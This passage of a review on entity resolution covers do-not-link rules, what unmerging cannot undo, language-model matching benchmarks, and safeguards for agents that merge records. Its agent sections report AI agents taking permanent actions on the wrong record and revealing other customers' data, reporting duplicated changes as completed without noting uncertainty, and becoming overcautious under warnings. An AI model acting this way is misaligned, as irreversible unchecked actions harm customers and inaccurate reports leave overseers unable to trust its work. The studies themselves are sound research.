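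The hospital therefore needs to store a rule never to join these two records. When a reviewer at a Veterans Affairs hospital rejects a proposed duplicate, the software adds the pair to a national "do not link" file. It then stops suggesting the pair and blocks users from adding it back by hand. Aidbox marks patients as non-duplicates at the end of an unmerge, and HL7's draft includes an error for attempts to merge patients already marked as different. On Wikidata, an editor can add a statement that one entry is "different from" another, and the merge function by default rejects pairs linked this way.

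Such a rule works only if it applies to every way of changing the data. The Department of Veterans Affairs warns hospitals not to change a pair's status directly in the database, because a direct change doesn't create an entry in the "do not link" file. An agent with direct database access could easily make this mistake. The pair would look rejected on the local system, but the national matcher could suggest it again.

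The rule also has to cover indirect joins, because a new, sparse record that matches both twins could link them. A ban that applies to whole clusters, like the one Möser and Narayanan used for Bitcoin addresses, prevents this.

A ban must also stay attached to the right people. If the hospital later merges one twin's record into a newer record of the same twin, the ban has to move to the newer record. Giving a retired record number to a new patient is also risky, because an old ban or reference could then apply to a stranger. The Veterans Affairs software prevents such reuse by keeping a small stub of each retired record.

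Reviewers sometimes separate records that do match, so they need a way to remove the ban on merging them. At Veterans Affairs hospitals, changing a pair's status back to "potential duplicate" deactivates the entry. Under HL7's draft, someone must remove the earlier marking before trying the merge again. It makes sense to require new evidence before removing a ban, since a high match score may have caused the first mistake.

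### What an undo function can't recover

Restoring the hospital's own records doesn't correct copies held elsewhere. HL7 gives the example of a clinic that downloads a patient's results and then asks periodically for anything new. If the hospital merges another patient's record into that one, the clinic can miss the other record's older results, because they don't count as new. After an unmerge, a clinic that downloaded John Smith's merged record in March might never learn that two of the blood tests belong to someone else. The hospital needs a list of everyone who received the merged record, and a way to tell them about the split.

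HL7 notes that redirecting a signed record also invalidates its digital signature, because the record's contents change. If the hospital kept the original version, it can restore the valid signature, but if it kept only a list of changes, it must reproduce the signed version exactly or ask the signer to sign again.

Separating merged records cannot undo a disclosure. If the second John Smith opened his online record in March, he may have read about the first man's allergy and blood tests. The separation stops him from seeing more, but he still knows what he read. Likewise, the Russian woman still knows what border staff told her about a Canadian's immigration history.

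The merge may also have changed medical decisions. The merged record showed a penicillin allergy, so a doctor treating the second man for an infection might have avoided penicillin and prescribed something less effective. After the split, his record no longer shows the allergy that explains the prescription, and a doctor reading it later might conclude that he had an allergy nobody wrote down.

The hospital should keep a copy of the merged record as it stood just before the split, and note the dates when doctors were using it. With only the two restored records, a doctor could not tell what a colleague saw in March. Aidbox removes its record of the merge during an unmerge, though it keeps audit logs.

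## Tests of language models that match records and act on them

What an agent does before it merges records matters a great deal because a false merge is so hard to repair. Researchers have extensively tested how well language models judge whether two records match. Tests of agents that can also change the records are newer and fewer.

### Accuracy on pairs of records

The largest public test uses sanctions lists, which banks must check their customers against. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, released 755,540 pairs of records from OpenSanctions, a database that combines 293 such sources. OpenSanctions analysts judged about two thirds of the pairs by hand. Smith and colleagues compared the database's rule-based matcher with language models released up to late 2025:

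| Matcher | Precision | Recall | Non-matching pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 84.5% | 99.4% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.8% | 99.4% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 91.8% | 99.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.7% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 3% |

The last column is a new calculation from the published error shares. The rule-based matcher accepts most non-matching pairs because OpenSanctions set it to miss almost no true matches and left analysts to reject the false ones. It gave a score of 0.98 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name but different fathers and national ID numbers. GPT-4o has the highest F1, but Claude Opus 4.5 makes about a third fewer false matches, so it would be the safer choice for permanent merges.

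These precision figures would not hold for an ordinary customer database. In the test, 77% of the pairs matched, compared with only about one in twelve of the pairs compared in Winkler's 1990 census files. If GPT-4o had the same error rates when only one pair in twelve matched, about 30% of the pairs it accepted would be false matches.

The test also contains many easy pairs. A third of them follow automatically from other matches, because if two records describe the same politician, the two records of the office that politician held also match. If GPT-4o accepted all of these, about 2.1% of its other matches were false, compared with 1.2% of all its matches.

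The wording of a prompt changes the kind of errors a model makes. With the standard prompt, 10.2% of the pairs that the small model Llama 3.1 8B accepted as matches were false. With wording found by a program, that share fell to 2.0%, while recall dropped from 98.7% to 94.0%. An agent making permanent merges would make about a fifth as many false ones with the new wording, although Smith and colleagues call such gains modest because F1 rose by only 1.9 points.

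The standard prompt would work badly for such an agent. It instructs the model to look for conflicts and treat a match as the default, adding that "absence of data is NOT evidence of difference". The two J. Smith records don't conflict, so a model that followed the prompt would match them. This default makes sense for a bank that must not overlook a sanctioned person, since an analyst can dismiss a false alarm.

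Larger models do not always match records more accurately. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained matchers 1,215 times, varying the design, the starting model, its size and the dataset. When the training data differed from the test data, larger models could rely more on patterns that happened to work in training, and their precision fell. Models that write out their answer performed best on unfamiliar data. A company would therefore benefit from testing a matcher of any size on its own records.

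Judging whether two records match is also easier than finding the matching records in a dataset. *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025) tested general-purpose models on removing duplicates from a dataset. The models reliably found exact copies but almost never found duplicates that differed slightly. An agent that only reads through a customer list may therefore miss many duplicates, though this is less dangerous than merging records that belong to different customers.

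### Whether the scores can support thresholds

The cost thresholds described earlier require a match probability, but a language model often returns only "yes" or "no". Zhang and colleagues note that developers can derive a score from the probability the model assigns to the word "yes". Developers can also prompt the model for a numerical confidence score. Either score can be far from the true probability that the records match.

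In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to match products, research papers, songs and companies. They grouped pairs by score and compared each group's average score with the share of its pairs that matched. The average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each group, ranged from 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points across six datasets.

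That looks accurate, but nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, and most pairs were non-matches. In one product dataset, the average gap was 1.9 points but the gap in the worst group was 93 points, though that group may have contained only a handful of pairs. A review band would normally cover scores between the extremes, and the low average is weak evidence that those scores are accurate.

Kamsteeg and colleagues reduced the average gap by up to 24% with temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, for example, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. In the same product dataset, the worst gap fell only from 93 points to 85. The method keeps the pairs in the same order, so a false match that scored above a true one still does.

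Stated confidence can also be too coarse for a cut-off to help much. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether citations are real. The models used so few distinct confidence values that choosing the best cut-off improved F1 by less than 0.35 points for seven of eight tools. If a matcher gives 0.95 to most of the pairs it accepts, cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.94 have almost the same effect, and a cut-off of 0.96 rejects most of them.

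*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets two thresholds for a working entity resolution system, with a review band between them, much as Fellegi and Sunter did. It calculates the expected results by assuming that the system's probabilities are accurate, the assumption most in doubt for a language model.

A safer approach is to treat the score as a ranking and measure how many accepted matches are correct. *FIRME* (2026), which describes a memory system for investors, reports such a check. Claude Opus 4.6 scored possible matches for 5,610 names from investor calls that simpler rules could not resolve. Two annotators each checked 100 accepted matches at cut-offs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the developers chose 0.8 as a compromise between precision and the number of matches.

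An audit of this size can support a provisional link, but it can't justify the 0.9993 cut-off that applied when a false merge cost $601. Even if the annotators had checked 200 different matches and found no errors, the true error rate could still have been 1.5%, about 20 times the rate that cut-off allows.

### Models in place of reviewers

A company could ask two language models to judge each pair and send a person only the pairs they disagree on. Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) tested this in *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, using 2,000 payment descriptions that experts had already matched to merchants. For each description, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B each chose a merchant from about 20 candidates or answered that none matched.

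The program accepted a match if both models chose the same merchant with a stated confidence of at least 0.86. It recorded "no match" if neither made a choice with a confidence of at least 0.80. The results were:

| Outcome | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match accepted | 938 | 5 |
| No match recorded | 695 | 46 |
| Sent for review | 367 | – |

The accepted matches were right 99.5% of the time, so the stated confidence of 0.86 was too low here. Huang and colleagues warn that this confidence is "not a calibrated probability". Raising the cut-off to 0.95 left one error among 467 matches. With so few errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% at either cut-off, so the test can't show that the stricter cut-off is safer.

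The 46 wrong "no match" decisions never reached the review queue, because the models agreed on them. In 43 of them, neither model had named any candidate, so no change to the confidence cut-off would have helped. Human review has the same weakness when a third person sees only the pairs on which the first two disagree. Most of the models' errors were of the kind that does less harm when merges are permanent. In five comparisons, more thinking time made the models 1.8 to 5 times slower with no clear gain in accuracy.

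The experts' labels may contain mistakes, and Huang and colleagues chose the models and prompts using the same 2,000 cases. They therefore present the results as a guide to this task rather than a forecast for other tasks. A company that adopted the method would need people to check samples of the agreed decisions as well as the disputed ones.

### Answers that contradict each other

If a model decides that A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C, at least one of those decisions is wrong. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models lack this kind of consistency. Its example is an older model that answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether birds have feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

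*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews similar problems when models rank items by comparing them. Models often prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, especially when the items are similar in quality, and their preferences can depend on which item comes first in the prompt. This is only indirect evidence about matching, but it is easy to test whether order also affects how a model matches records. If a model calls two records a match in one order but not in the other, an agent has good reason to leave them unmerged.

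Asking a language model about every pair of records can expose contradictions in its answers. When ten links join eleven records in a chain, 45 other pairs remain, and De Meer Pardo and Braschler point out that the consistency check is more informative when there are more such pairs. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how programs instead infer matches by transitive closure so that they can ask fewer questions. This removes the check that could have revealed a false link.

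Models match records more accurately when they can compare candidates. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found that asking which of two candidates fits better raised F1 by 10.7 points over judging each pair alone, and that asking the model to select from a list added another 5.3 points. It also describes a study in which rankings based on a single run of each test conflicted with a majority vote of three runs in 83% of conditions, so a small difference between models in a single run is weak evidence that one is better.

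### When an agent may act

An accurate matcher helps only if the agent compares the right records and acts on the result. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when a request might refer to more than one record. In its main example, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the database contains two reservations under that name.

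The request takes for granted that only one reservation fits. Linguists call such an unstated claim a presupposition. People normally let one pass unless they have a reason to object, and Zhao and colleagues argue that a search result can give an agent that reason. Under their standard, an agent may act only if every claim behind the action meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

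- Settled: what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- Answered: the agent asked about the claim, and the user confirmed it or explicitly told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- Disclosed: the agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

Let σ be the set of database states that fit everything the agent has observed, and φ the set of states in which the claim is true. The evidence settles the claim if σ lies entirely within φ, and refutes it if the two sets don't overlap. Otherwise the claim is open. If a search returns one reservation without saying whether others exist, σ includes states with one reservation and states with two, so the claim that there is only one remains open even if it is true.

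The standard is stricter than the calculations described earlier, which weigh the harm of errors, because it requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a second reservation is. Tepping's rule would let the agent act if the chance of error were small enough given the harm a mistake would do. The stricter standard suits cases where nobody can estimate that chance, but it could lead to many unnecessary questions.

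### What agents did with a second record

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates, such as cancelling a flight reservation. Each gives the agent one tool to search, one to open a record, and one to change the record, whose description says the action is permanent. The instructions tell the agent only its role. The researchers tested 36 earlier agents, built on models from many companies, and ran each one 80 times in every condition. They also tested the three newest models available to them from Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

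The table shows how often the agents carried out the permanent action:

| Records that fit | What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
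| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

Earlier agents often acted despite having enough information to know about the second record. Most could report the count correctly when asked separately, yet most of those still acted in at least a quarter of runs. Agents acted in 8% of runs when they opened the second record and in 74% when they didn't. They chose whether to open it, so part of this gap may exist because some agents were more cautious. But the researchers controlled what the search returned, so showing both records caused the drop from 54% to 20%.

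The newest models opened the second record every time the search counted it, and then never acted. More reasoning seems to encourage this. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, it went from opening the second record in 8% of runs to 95%, and from taking a permanent action in 95% to 3%. When only one record fitted, it still acted almost every time.

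A warning in the instructions, which told agents to ask when a description fitted more than one record, worked less selectively. Under the count, it cut permanent actions by the earlier agents from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 agents then acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the search had listed the only matching record. Seven used the warning as intended, acting reliably when one record matched and much less often when two did. An overcautious agent is safe but not much use, and its owner may be tempted to remove the warning.

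Agents were more careful when the user made a false claim about a record they already had, apparently because they checked the claim. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said that it was empty, but the folder contained one file. The 27 agents that acted reliably when such claims were true deleted the folder in 28% of runs when the record gave a file count and 29% when it listed the file. Without the user's claim, they deleted it in 67% and 69% of runs.

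A false claim about other records had the opposite effect. When users added "There is only one" to the reservation request, reliable earlier agents acted despite a count of two in 78% of runs, up from 65%. One agent, GLM-4.7, went from 9% to 95% and almost stopped opening the second record. The newest models still never acted when the count was two.

### A limit on every agent

The newest models failed when nothing signalled a second reservation, and Zhao and colleagues prove that better reasoning can't solve this problem. If two situations differ only in whether one or two reservations fit the name, and every search the agent may run gives the same results in both, the agent is equally likely in both to act before asking its first question.

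The proof goes step by step. The agent starts with the same information in both situations, so each possible first move has the same probability in both. Any search returns the same results, or results with the same probabilities, so the probabilities of each next move are also the same. This continues until the agent acts or asks. If the search results differ slightly, the probability of acting can differ by at most the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of possible histories. If that distance is 5%, an agent can act at most 5 percentage points less often with two reservations than with one.

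A warning or an approval rule that relies on the same information therefore lowers the rate of acting equally in both situations. In the experiments, when the search returned only the first match, the added warning made many agents more cautious, but each agent's rate of acting with two reservations stayed within 9 percentage points of its rate with one. To be more careful only when necessary, an agent needs a new source of evidence, such as a better search tool or an answer from the user.

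The same argument applies to merging. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of customer records that an agent's tools cannot tell apart from the J. Smith pair, and in 50 of them the two records belong to different people. An agent that merges 800 of these pairs should expect about 40 false merges, and a more cautious agent that merges 200 should expect about ten. The expected share of false merges is 5% in both cases, because neither agent can tell which pairs are true matches.

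### Two customers with the same name

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a hidden second record causes harm in the retail part of tau-bench, a standard benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with orders and accounts. One of the agent's search tools takes a name and zip code and returns the first customer who matches. No two customers in the original data share both, so they added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks.

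Thirteen earlier agents each completed a conversation for every task, 1,131 in total for each version of the search. These are the results when the simulated user knew their own street address:

| Search tool | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one such customer exists | – | – | 66.0% |
| Returns the first match, which is the other customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
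| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns every match, with streets partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Asks for the street and returns only a matching account | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

In most conversations with a wrong change, the agent hadn't questioned the account beforehand. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol made the same mistake in 18 of 80 conversations, although they had always investigated a second record when a tool reported one. The first-match search caused no wrong changes when the right customer came first in the database. A company could therefore use such a tool for years before the order of two records exposed the fault.

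*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports a similar rate. Agents that were set up to act chose the right tool every time but used it on the wrong person or thing in roughly a quarter of runs. Checking the target's identity stopped these errors but left some ambiguous tasks undone.

Returning every match reduced wrong changes but exposed the other customer's information. Hiding part of each street address created a new problem, because agents read the options aloud to let the user choose and named the other customer's street in almost two thirds of the conversations where this could happen. The street check avoided both problems by withholding all accounts until the user gave an address that matched one.

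The zeros for the street check follow from its design, so the experiment's new finding is that agents could still complete the tasks. The check depends on the user being truthful and knowing the street. Anyone else who knows the street could also pass, so a real company would also need to verify who is asking. The researchers did not test the check with users who lied or had forgotten their address. They also did not separate the effect of asking for the street from the effect of hiding the accounts.

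A question helps only if the answer can distinguish the records. For example, asking "Are you John Smith?" doesn't help when both customers have that name. In retail tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol changed the wrong account a total of 14 times after raising a doubt about it. None of these changes followed an answer that identified the right account, and ten followed an answer that could not have identified it.

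Search tools that return only one of several matches seem to be rare. Zhao and colleagues found only four clear cases in a survey of 418 search tools. However, some tools that connect agents to other software limit the number of results, and about 40% of these did not indicate that more existed. Most of that 40% return at least ten results, so the danger is greatest with common names. In 73 of the 85 cases, the underlying service reported that there were more results, but the tool discarded that information.

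### Undoing and disclosing

An undo function should make Zhao and colleagues' standard easier to meet, since an agent can act first and then mention its doubt. They tested this with 13 earlier agents by adding a restore tool and stating in the action's description that the action could be undone at any time. Several agents that had held back now acted more often. For four of them, the increase was 21 to 44 percentage points when the request named another record first.

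The agents seldom told the user about the other record. Twelve of the 13 agents acted when the search count showed a second match, and 11 of those mentioned another match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The undo function therefore encouraged the agents to act, but they often did so without telling the user what they needed to know to reverse a mistake. This test did not include the newest models.

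Newer agents can also leave problems out of their reports. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studied agents whose tools failed in ways that made it unclear whether a change had gone through. In 1,279 runs, an agent repeated a change that had already succeeded. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Agents were no more careful with changes they couldn't undo, such as sending an email. Claude Opus 5.5 made duplicate changes in 23% of runs with a fault.

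Repeating a merge can be harmful too, because HL7's draft standard allows the second request to have a different effect from the first. A company that relies on an agent's own summary to find false merges could miss most of them. A log kept by the database would be more reliable.

### Agents that merge or delete

Zhao and colleagues' agents had to choose a record and change it, but they never had to decide whether two records describe the same person and then combine them. The most reassuring result, that the newest models stopped whenever they found two records, therefore tells us less about merging. An agent cleaning up duplicates expects to find two records, so it would have no reason to treat the second as a warning.

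A user may also assume that records match when asking for a merge, as in Attio's sample instruction to combine John Smith's duplicate contact records. Under Zhao and colleagues' standard, the agent would have to find evidence that they match, ask the user, or disclose the doubt while the merge could still be undone. The last option isn't available in HubSpot, where users can't unmerge records. The retail solution may not work either, because the customers whose records need merging are usually not in the conversation to supply a street address.

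The closest experiment is in *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that merges an agent's overlapping notes from long conversations. A language model judges each proposed merge under three prompts, which cover lost facts, future questions, and omissions or contradictions. A merge needs at least two verdicts of no loss, or all three if one of the notes has often helped answer earlier questions. The system archives the original notes so that it can reverse a merge.

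An independent audit of 100 merges found no lost information, so the true rate of loss is probably below 2.95%. Deleting notes that seemed unimportant destroyed needed evidence in 64 to 84% of audited cases, so Anand and colleagues left deletion out of the main system. But the merge audit checked for lost information rather than mistaken identity, so a merge that combined notes about two different J. Smiths could pass if it kept every fact. The merged note also takes the date of the newest original, so an old phone number could look current.

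Deletion can lose information even when the matching is right. *VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed duplicates from a collection of 50,000 captioned images. In 50 sampled clusters, keeping only one record per cluster meant deleting 187 records. Between 70 and 141 of those deletions lost a fact that no remaining caption contained, depending on how strictly two AI auditors counted. A more careful method, using a model that reads both images and text, deleted only 28 records, and 5 to 15 of those deletions lost facts.

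The same experiment shows that a test on separate pairs can miss a large number of errors that appear when records are clustered. An ordinary statistical classifier made no false links among the labelled test pairs, but its clusters joined more than 7.7 million pairs of records of different things. As in the Walmart study of clustering, chains of links caused these false matches. Limiting the size of each cluster reduced that number to 385.

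Even a correct merge can produce a wrong record if the program keeps the wrong values. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to combine matched records. The combined values were right 76.1% of the time when a language model supplied the examples used to choose between conflicting values, and 81.6% when people did. Much of the gap arose because the model gave a company's current headquarters or revenue when the source described an earlier date.

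*DataGovBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that manage data, includes a task to remove duplicate customers. In its sample data, the duplicate records share a customer number, so the agent doesn't need to judge whether similar records belong to the same person. An experiment closer to the J. Smith case would include different customers with similar records, let the agent search for more evidence, and count how many of its permanent merges were false.

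Real incidents don't yet fill this gap, because the false merges documented in hospitals and at the Home Office didn't involve AI agents. The absence of agents from these cases is weak evidence that they are safe, since a company may not notice a false merge for months and its records may not show whether a person or an agent made it.

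## Proposed safeguards for agents that merge records

Fellegi and Sunter's three-zone design assumes that someone chose in advance which fields to compare, that the program judges each pair separately, and that every doubtful pair goes to a reviewer. The agent that Papadakis and colleagues propose meets none of these conditions. It decides what to look up, bases each step on the results of the previous one, and chooses when to ask a person.

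An agent that chooses its own evidence can overestimate the odds of a match if it ignores searches that found nothing. Suppose a web search finds a page supporting a match 50% of the time when two records match and 10% of the time when they don't. A supporting page from a single search multiplies the odds of a match by five. But if the agent ran five independent searches and only one found such a page, the combined results should roughly halve the odds, because they are about half as likely for a matching pair as for a non-matching one. An agent that counts only the successful search will still multiply the odds by five.

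Papadakis and colleagues describe all of their agent's matching decisions as interdependent, and note that research on uncertainty in entity resolution has covered only the matching step. One early mistake can change the evidence for many later pairs, so a company can't use the limits μ and λ to work out how many of an agent's merges will be wrong.

Agents can also merge records far faster than people can review them. In *MELD*, Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026) measured a limit of about 54 merges a second, or roughly 194,000 an hour, in their system for combining agents' memories. A person who took 30 seconds per merge would need about 1,600 hours to check an hour's merges at that rate. If the agent sent reviewers only the cases it was unsure about, they would never see its confident mistakes.

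### Counting one source several times

An agent can also become confident by finding the same evidence repeatedly. Beránek gives a hypothetical example in which Acme Cloud is a brand of a company called Acme Global, and Acme AI, Inc. is an unrelated startup. An agent guesses that Acme Cloud and Acme AI are the same company and searches on that basis. A trade directory and a news index return three items that seem to confirm the guess, but all three come from the same promotional announcement.

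Suppose the agent starts with a match probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, and treats each item as ten times as likely to appear if the firms are the same:

| Times the agent counts the announcement | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a match | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 to 1 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 to 1 | 0.9975 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4,000 to 1 | 0.99975 |

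Multiplying the ratios is correct only when the pieces of evidence are independent. A copy appears whenever the original does, so it adds no evidence, and the ratio for all three items is still 10. Counting the announcement twice squares that ratio to 100. In the earlier calculations from the magazine publisher's prices, a permanent link needed a match probability of 0.993 if a false one cost $60.10, and 0.9993 if it cost $601. The match probability is below both cut-offs if the agent counts the announcement once, above only the lower one if it counts the announcement twice, and above both if it counts the announcement three times.

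Even a ratio of 10 is probably too high, because the agent put both names in its query and so selected pages that mention both. If such a page turns up 90% of the time when the firms are the same and 60% of the time when they are only business partners, the ratio is 1.5. The odds should then be 6 to 1 (a match probability of about 0.86) instead of 4,000 to 1.

### A checkpoint before the merge

Beránek proposes letting the agent reason with uncertain evidence while restricting the evidence that can authorise a permanent change. The agent may go on suspecting that the two Acme firms are one, and may keep searching on that basis. To merge them, it has to satisfy a separate program, the supervisor:

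1. Each search result first goes into quarantine. If the supervisor finds no conflict with the stored evidence, it releases the result to the agent, marked "unverified".
2. When the agent proposes a merge, the supervisor uses the company's policy to work out what must be true, such as that both records describe the same legal entity. The agent can't substitute an easier claim.
3. A separate process decides which evidence may count towards that claim. The agent's own confidence is not enough, and neither is a language model's label of "verified". Items with the same recorded origin don't count as independent support.
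4. If support is missing or a conflict remains unresolved, the supervisor defers the merge. If approved evidence shows that the entities differ, it rejects the merge.
5. Otherwise, the supervisor makes the change in an isolated copy and checks it again. It commits the merge only if the records, evidence and policy are still the ones it checked.

The three Acme items would not justify the merge, since a partnership doesn't make two firms one legal entity. An acquisition wouldn't be enough either. But a legal record showing that one firm had changed its name could justify a merge if it covered the right dates. Dates also matter for identification numbers. In another of Beránek's examples, a supplier number first belongs to one company and later to an unrelated one, so a matching number is evidence for a merge only if both records come from the same period.

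A reviewer can supply evidence or change the policy, after which the supervisor decides again, but the reviewer can't override the supervisor directly. The same procedure applies to splitting a merged record, because showing that a merge had poor support doesn't prove that the records belong to different entities.

Beránek presents this design as a concept without an implementation, and nobody has tested it. It doesn't prevent wrong guesses, and it can miss a shared source if the record doesn't show the connection. It also leaves the hardest part, deciding what counts as proof, to the company's policy and the process that approves evidence. Two firms may have entries in a public register, but someone still has to decide what would prove that the two J. Smiths are one customer.

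Deferring a merge when evidence conflicts helps only if the program detects the conflict. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) tested MOSAIC, a memory system, on 50 errors that researchers had inserted into guidelines for treating high blood pressure. MOSAIC missed 34% of them. About 60% of the misses were contradictions between facts stored far apart, and the rest were wrong numbers that looked plausible.

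An unverified page can also cause the opposite problem by blocking a correct merge that it seems to conflict with. Beránek acknowledges that noisy or malicious information could do this.

### Combining the memories of several agents

MELD, the system that Lovén and colleagues built, does exist and has test results. It deals with facts that agents have stored from earlier work, which different agents may have phrased differently. When one agent sends a fact to another, the receiving system does one of five things:

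- It rejects the fact if it is stale or someone has already withdrawn it.
- It inserts the fact if nothing related is in memory.
- It records a conflict if the new fact contradicts the closest stored one, and keeps both.
- It merges the two if they mean the same thing in the same context and the sender has enough authority.
- Otherwise, it links them as related.

In Lovén and colleagues' example, an agent in the EU holds the rule "Customer data must be retained for seven years". MELD merges this rule with a reworded version from another EU agent. It links the same rule from a US agent but keeps it separate, because it applies in a different jurisdiction. A rule that the data must be deleted after two years conflicts with the first, and MELD leaves the conflict for someone with authority to settle.

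A merge in MELD is closer to a link, because it keeps the reworded fact, marks it as superseded and connects it to the original. Each decision produces a record called a Patch, which lists the outcome, the fact it affected, the resulting changes and the tests that led to them. Only a Patch can change the memory. This provides much of the history needed to undo a merge.

Lovén and colleagues tested MELD's merge decisions on 104 constructed pairs of facts. MELD wrongly merged one of the 78 pairs that should have stayed apart, and seven when it ran without its check for contradictions. It merged 77% of the true duplicates. With so few pairs, the true rate of false merges could be as high as 6.9%, and real facts may be harder to judge than constructed ones.

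Another test simulated a network split by withholding messages while the two sides gave the same fact different statuses. With MELD, all three computers agreed in 30 of 30 runs after the connection returned. Under "last writer wins", in which each computer keeps whichever update it received last, they agreed in only 11 of 30. MELD does better because its statuses have a fixed order, from active to revoked, and each computer applies the strongest one it has received, whatever the order of arrival. MELD also recovered in all ten runs of a smaller test over a real long-distance network.

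The computers can still all reach the same wrong result. If an agent with the necessary authority wrongly revokes a fact, every computer will treat it as revoked. The links between facts also depend on the order in which the facts are delivered. When Lovén and colleagues delivered the same 16 facts in 200 random orders, they got 177 different results.

### Errors when agents rewrite their own notes

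Many agents also condense their past work into notes, which can lose information much as a merge does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 do this with puzzles it could already solve. On 33 puzzles, its average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

They then varied what the model could do to its notes, using the same kind of puzzle:

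| Memory method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original examples and write no notes | 76.6% |

Accuracy rose by 20 points when the model couldn't see its earlier notes while adding new ones. This fits Beránek's concern that an early mistake can shape how an agent reads later evidence. When the model had to condense its examples every round, it often combined different types of puzzle, although it could separate them when allowed to keep the originals. These results concern lessons about puzzles, so they are only indirect evidence about customer records. Notes can also help. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 48% after 400 steps of managing its own memory, down from a peak of 58% but above the 40% it scored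 with no memory.

In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) studied a task closer to entity resolution. Their program had to decide whether a new message, such as one changing a meeting time, updated a fact already in memory. A simple rule failed to file 245 messages but never filed one under the wrong fact. Four language models each missed 5 to 25 messages but misfiled 13 to 93.

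The rule still gave better results. It retrieved the current value, without any outdated value or a namesake's details, for 78% of queries, compared with 56 to 64% for the models. If the program misses an update, the old and new values both stay visible, but if it misfiles one, an unrelated fact that is still true can drop out of use. The experiment shows why finding more matches can make a memory worse, although the models were small and current ones may do better.

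Checking each update can keep some errors rare. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports that a system with such checks left something out in 8.08% of updates, distorted a fact in 0.14% and invented one in 0.01%, as judged by another model. If omissions are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 updates is about 81%, which is a good reason to keep the originals.

Errors in memory also affect what agents do later. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent always solved without memory but failed with it. A model that compared the runs traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 20% of the failures, the item itself was wrong.

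### Keeping links provisional

The best-supported safeguard is to store provisional links by default and merge only for a good reason. Links were usually cheaper at the magazine publisher's prices, they are much easier to repair, and the memory experiments support keeping original information.

*DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that follows this approach. It links companies with similar names but never merges them, and works out which one a user means when a question arrives. The test included only 15 questions with an ambiguous company name. The system handled 12 of them correctly (80%), while none of eight other systems handled more than six (40%).

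The result is also weak evidence about links in particular, because several of the other systems kept all the original text too. DISCERN's accuracy across all questions fell from 89% to 33% when it could take only one or two lookup steps, so a large part of its success came from careful reading. It was also worse than one of the simpler systems at keeping similar companies' facts apart (82% correct against 90%).

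### Waiting periods and objections

A company could hold each proposed merge for a week and let the affected customers object. The main argument for this is that better evidence may arrive during the wait. Waiting reduced errors in linking Bitcoin addresses, but there new payments supplied evidence without anyone having to ask for it. Customer records may not change at all in a week.

Silence from customers would be only weak evidence of a match. Suppose 30% of people object to a false merge and 1% to a correct one. If nobody objects to a merge with a match probability of 0.95, the probability rises only to about 0.964. The company would also have to contact the two customers separately, without showing either one the other's details. People who have moved or don't read the language of the notice may never respond, so the company shouldn't treat their silence as consent.

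### Limits on size and speed

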